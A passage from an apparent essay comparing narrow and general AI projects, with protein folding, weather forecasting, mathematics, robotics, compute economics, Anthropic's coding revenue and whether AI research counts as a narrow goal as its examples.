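General models still can't do this task on their own. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without tools, and scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares three of the chat models with a random chain of points and with ESMFold, a specialised program published in 2023.

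| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 proteins | Proteins released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Hardware can't explain this gap, since the companies behind the chat models have far more compute than anyone has used to train a folding program. Data explains a good deal of it. OpenDDE, another specialised program, scored 0.94 on the full FoldBench set when given each protein's evolutionary relatives, and only 0.44 when given the single sequence alone. Parts of a protein that touch often change together during evolution, so the relatives contain clues to its shape. The form of the answer matters too, because it is awkward to describe a shape by writing hundreds of exact coordinates as text.

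A general language model can learn to predict how proteins fold with help from a specialised model. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) added small trainable parts to Qwen3-8B, a general language model, and trained it for about three weeks on eight GPUs. The resulting model scored 0.840 on FoldBench, against 0.832 for a dedicated program with about as many trained weights. It received each protein through a separate model that had already learned from protein sequences, so the system combined the general and narrow approaches.

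It is unclear how adding protein folding affects a general model's other abilities. Calpha, another general model with folding added, lost 7 percentage points on a test of academic knowledge. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment by some of the same researchers that had the opposite result. They trained a model on questions about 1,000 protein structures, and its average score on ten other reasoning tests rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. This experiment changed only a small set of added weights, while Calpha's developers retrained all of their model's weights, which may be why the experiment did less damage.

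Some narrow projects in this field do use leading hardware. In November 2026 a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the latest CASP. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua news agency report, that the team ran several prediction programs in parallel on a Tianhe supercomputer and selected the best structures. The news came from the supercomputing centre, which naturally stressed the machine's role. The team also gave its programs more evolutionary data, so it is hard to say how much the supercomputer helped.

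### Weather, mathematics and robots

Conventional weather forecasting needs a great deal of compute because it simulates the atmosphere. Thompson and colleagues write that doubling a simulation's resolution takes eight times as much computation, and reaching the field's goal of one-kilometre resolution would take about 2,000 times as much.

Learned models avoid most of this computation. DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, for about four weeks on 32 TPUs. Those chips could have performed at most about 2 × 10^22 operations in that time, close to the figure for AlphaFold 2. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU and beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures tested. DeepMind released a separate hurricane model in June 2025, which predicted storm tracks in that year's Atlantic season better than the main American physics-based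 model.

Narrow systems still lead in weather, probably mainly because of the form of the data. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with about 235 million numbers at each step, and a language model would have to read all of them as text before it could start forecasting. GraphCast's low training cost is a little misleading, because it learned from decades of weather records that a European forecasting centre had reconstructed by running physical simulations on supercomputers somebody else had paid for.

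General models overtook narrow ones in mathematics within a year. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, earning a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language so that a computer could check every step. People first had to translate the problems into this language, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them. In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. By late 2026, general models were doing the leading work in mathematics.

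Mathematics suits language models far better than weather does. Problems and proofs are already text, and computers can check many of the answers, so developers can use the problems for reinforcement learning. A company that sells a general model has good reason to pay for this training, because it may make the model better at programming and science too. Even AlphaProof depended partly on a general model, since DeepMind used Gemini to translate about a million practice problems into the formal language.

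Robot control uses both general and narrow models. In 2022, Google trained RT-1 almost entirely on recordings of robots. For RT-2, in 2023, Google started with a general model of images and text and trained it to control a robot as well. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 only 32%. The general model could already recognize many objects, which robots would have taken years to learn by handling them. By 2025, Google DeepMind was building its robot models on Gemini, a general model. But a robot also has to react many times per second, so developers often combine a large general model with a small, fast one that controls the movements.

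### The case for a narrow project

A narrow project can get an excellent result with a tiny fraction of a frontier laboratory's compute. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast each needed less than a ten-thousandth of the 3.6 × 10^26 operations that OpenAI could have used for GPT-4.5. Even within biology, Epoch AI finds that the top specialised protein models use about a tenth as much training compute as the top protein language models, which are more general.

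A clear goal also helps a narrow project. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph quotes CASP co-founder John Moult, who says DeepMind chose protein folding because it could tell "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. When developers can measure progress that easily, they waste less compute on approaches that fail.

Investors will also pay for narrow projects with valuable products. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched to build on AlphaFold, introduced a system called IsoDDE in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports the company's claim that IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how unfamiliar proteins bind to small molecules such as drugs. Isomorphic is keeping its methods secret, as Scientific American reports, so competitors can't easily copy them.

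In May, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion. Anthropic spent that much on compute in less than three weeks of the third quarter. But $2.1 billion would be enough to rent about 100,000 H100s for a year, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to hold Isomorphic back.

Special-purpose chips could in principle give a narrow project a further advantage. D. E. Shaw Research, for example, built a series of supercomputers called Anton solely to simulate how molecules move. Anton could follow a small protein as it folded, which ordinary supercomputers were far too slow to do. But DeepMind's AlphaFold, running on Google's TPUs, made accurate structure prediction routine. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the movement, though Anton is still useful for studying how proteins move.

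Today most special-purpose AI hardware favours general models. Meta reports that chip makers and programmers have optimised GPUs and their software mostly for language models. Standard software handles sequences of equal length best, but some people have a much longer history of clicks than others. Padding the shorter histories with blanks could waste up to half of the computation. After a year of writing its own software, Meta had doubled GEM's efficiency, but only to 20–25% of the chips' maximum speed. Meta can afford this work, but a smaller narrow project that rents the same chips as a frontier laboratory may still get less useful compute from them.

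### The case against

A narrow project may have nothing left to do once it succeeds. The Financial Times reported in mid-2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members moved to other projects or to Isomorphic, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, left for Anthropic. Moult was not surprised. He said that from DeepMind's point of view, the team had achieved its goal and it was time to find the next one.

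Biologists still have plenty of work to do on proteins, such as reliably predicting how they switch between shapes. But a folding program, like Moravec's specialised computers, is hard to redirect because each new problem needs new data and often a new design.

A general model can also be cheaper to train than several narrow systems. If it costs G and each narrow system costs N, it is cheaper once it can do the work of more than G/N of them. Counting only compute, GPT-3 would have had to replace 25 projects the size of AlphaFold 2 to break even, and a model trained with 3.6 × 10^26 operations would have to replace 30,000.

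That comparison is too favourable to narrow projects, because compute is a small part of their cost. Each one needs its own researchers and data, and many potential uses are too small to justify that expense. A general model can serve these uses with almost no extra development. It can also use narrow systems as tools. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source atlas, generated by a program called ESMFold2, that is available to everyone, including frontier laboratories. A chat model that can't predict a protein's structure itself can look it up or run a folding program, so a narrow project's lead over a general competitor is often worth little unless the project keeps its system private.

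A narrow scientific system may also speed up only one step of a longer process. Suppose finding protein structures takes 10% of the time needed to develop a drug. Even if AI reduced that to zero, the other 90% would remain, and development would be only about 1.11 times as fast (1/0.9). To transform a whole science, a project would have to speed up nearly every slow step, including laboratory work and clinical trials, and it would then no longer be very narrow.

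### A general model for one market

Anthropic has combined some advantages of narrow and general projects. Its models are general, but much of its success in 2026 came from coding, where Epoch AI reports very rapid growth in demand.

Coding is an unusually good first market. A program either passes its tests or fails them, which helps both the developer training the model and the customer deciding whether to pay for it. Programmers will also tolerate a tool that needs some setup. Zuckerberg gave this tolerance as a reason AI agents had succeeded in coding before they succeeded with ordinary consumers.

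As a result, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later. Its compute bill roughly tripled between the first quarter and the third, but in the second quarter revenue covered all its operating costs, including compute.

The revenue also helped Anthropic get compute it had not yet earned the money to pay for, through contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. In April it began renting from CoreWeave as well. Coding paid for only part of this, because suppliers also invested in Anthropic and guaranteed some of its debts, and some of the revenue came from other work. But Anthropic probably could not have persuaded so many suppliers so quickly without its coding customers.

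Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its success in one market helped it buy more. A project that starts with a modest disadvantage in compute may therefore be able to catch up by choosing the right customers, as long as its model is already among the best.

Cursor had the same valuable, narrow market but much less compute. It turned to a general laboratory, xAI, for the compute to build better models. Their partnership, which began before SpaceX bought the company, let Cursor use the Colossus machines.

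### Is AI research a narrow goal?

A system that could only do AI research would be narrow in that it worked in a single field. But it would produce better AI, including general AI, so it might transform much more than that field. It could count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition if its discoveries caused the transition, but not under Davidson's, although the general system it built might.

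DeepMind has already shown on a small scale that a narrow project can speed up AI development. AlphaEvolve, which it announced in 2025, uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and keeps the best. One of its discoveries made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster and reduced the total training time by 1%. The goal was narrow, but AlphaEvolve depended on a general model that could already program.

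AI research is also a harder goal than Go or protein folding for a project with few chips. AlphaZero could play a practice game in seconds and determine the result with almost no computation. An AI researcher has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and some ideas work only at large scale. A project with few chips therefore can't run the most important experiments.

An outsider's most plausible route is to download a strong open model and train it to do AI research. RumiFold's developers needed only eight GPUs to teach a general model a new skill, so the specialised training might be affordable. The project would then need chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments, and it would have to compete with frontier laboratories that are pursuing the same goal and can run far more of both.

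Even with an excellent AI researcher, the project would still have to train a system. If training took 3.6 × 10^26 operations, 50 H100s would need almost 600 years. To finish within a year, the project would have to find methods about 600 times as efficient and keep them from laboratories that could immediately use them on a million chips.
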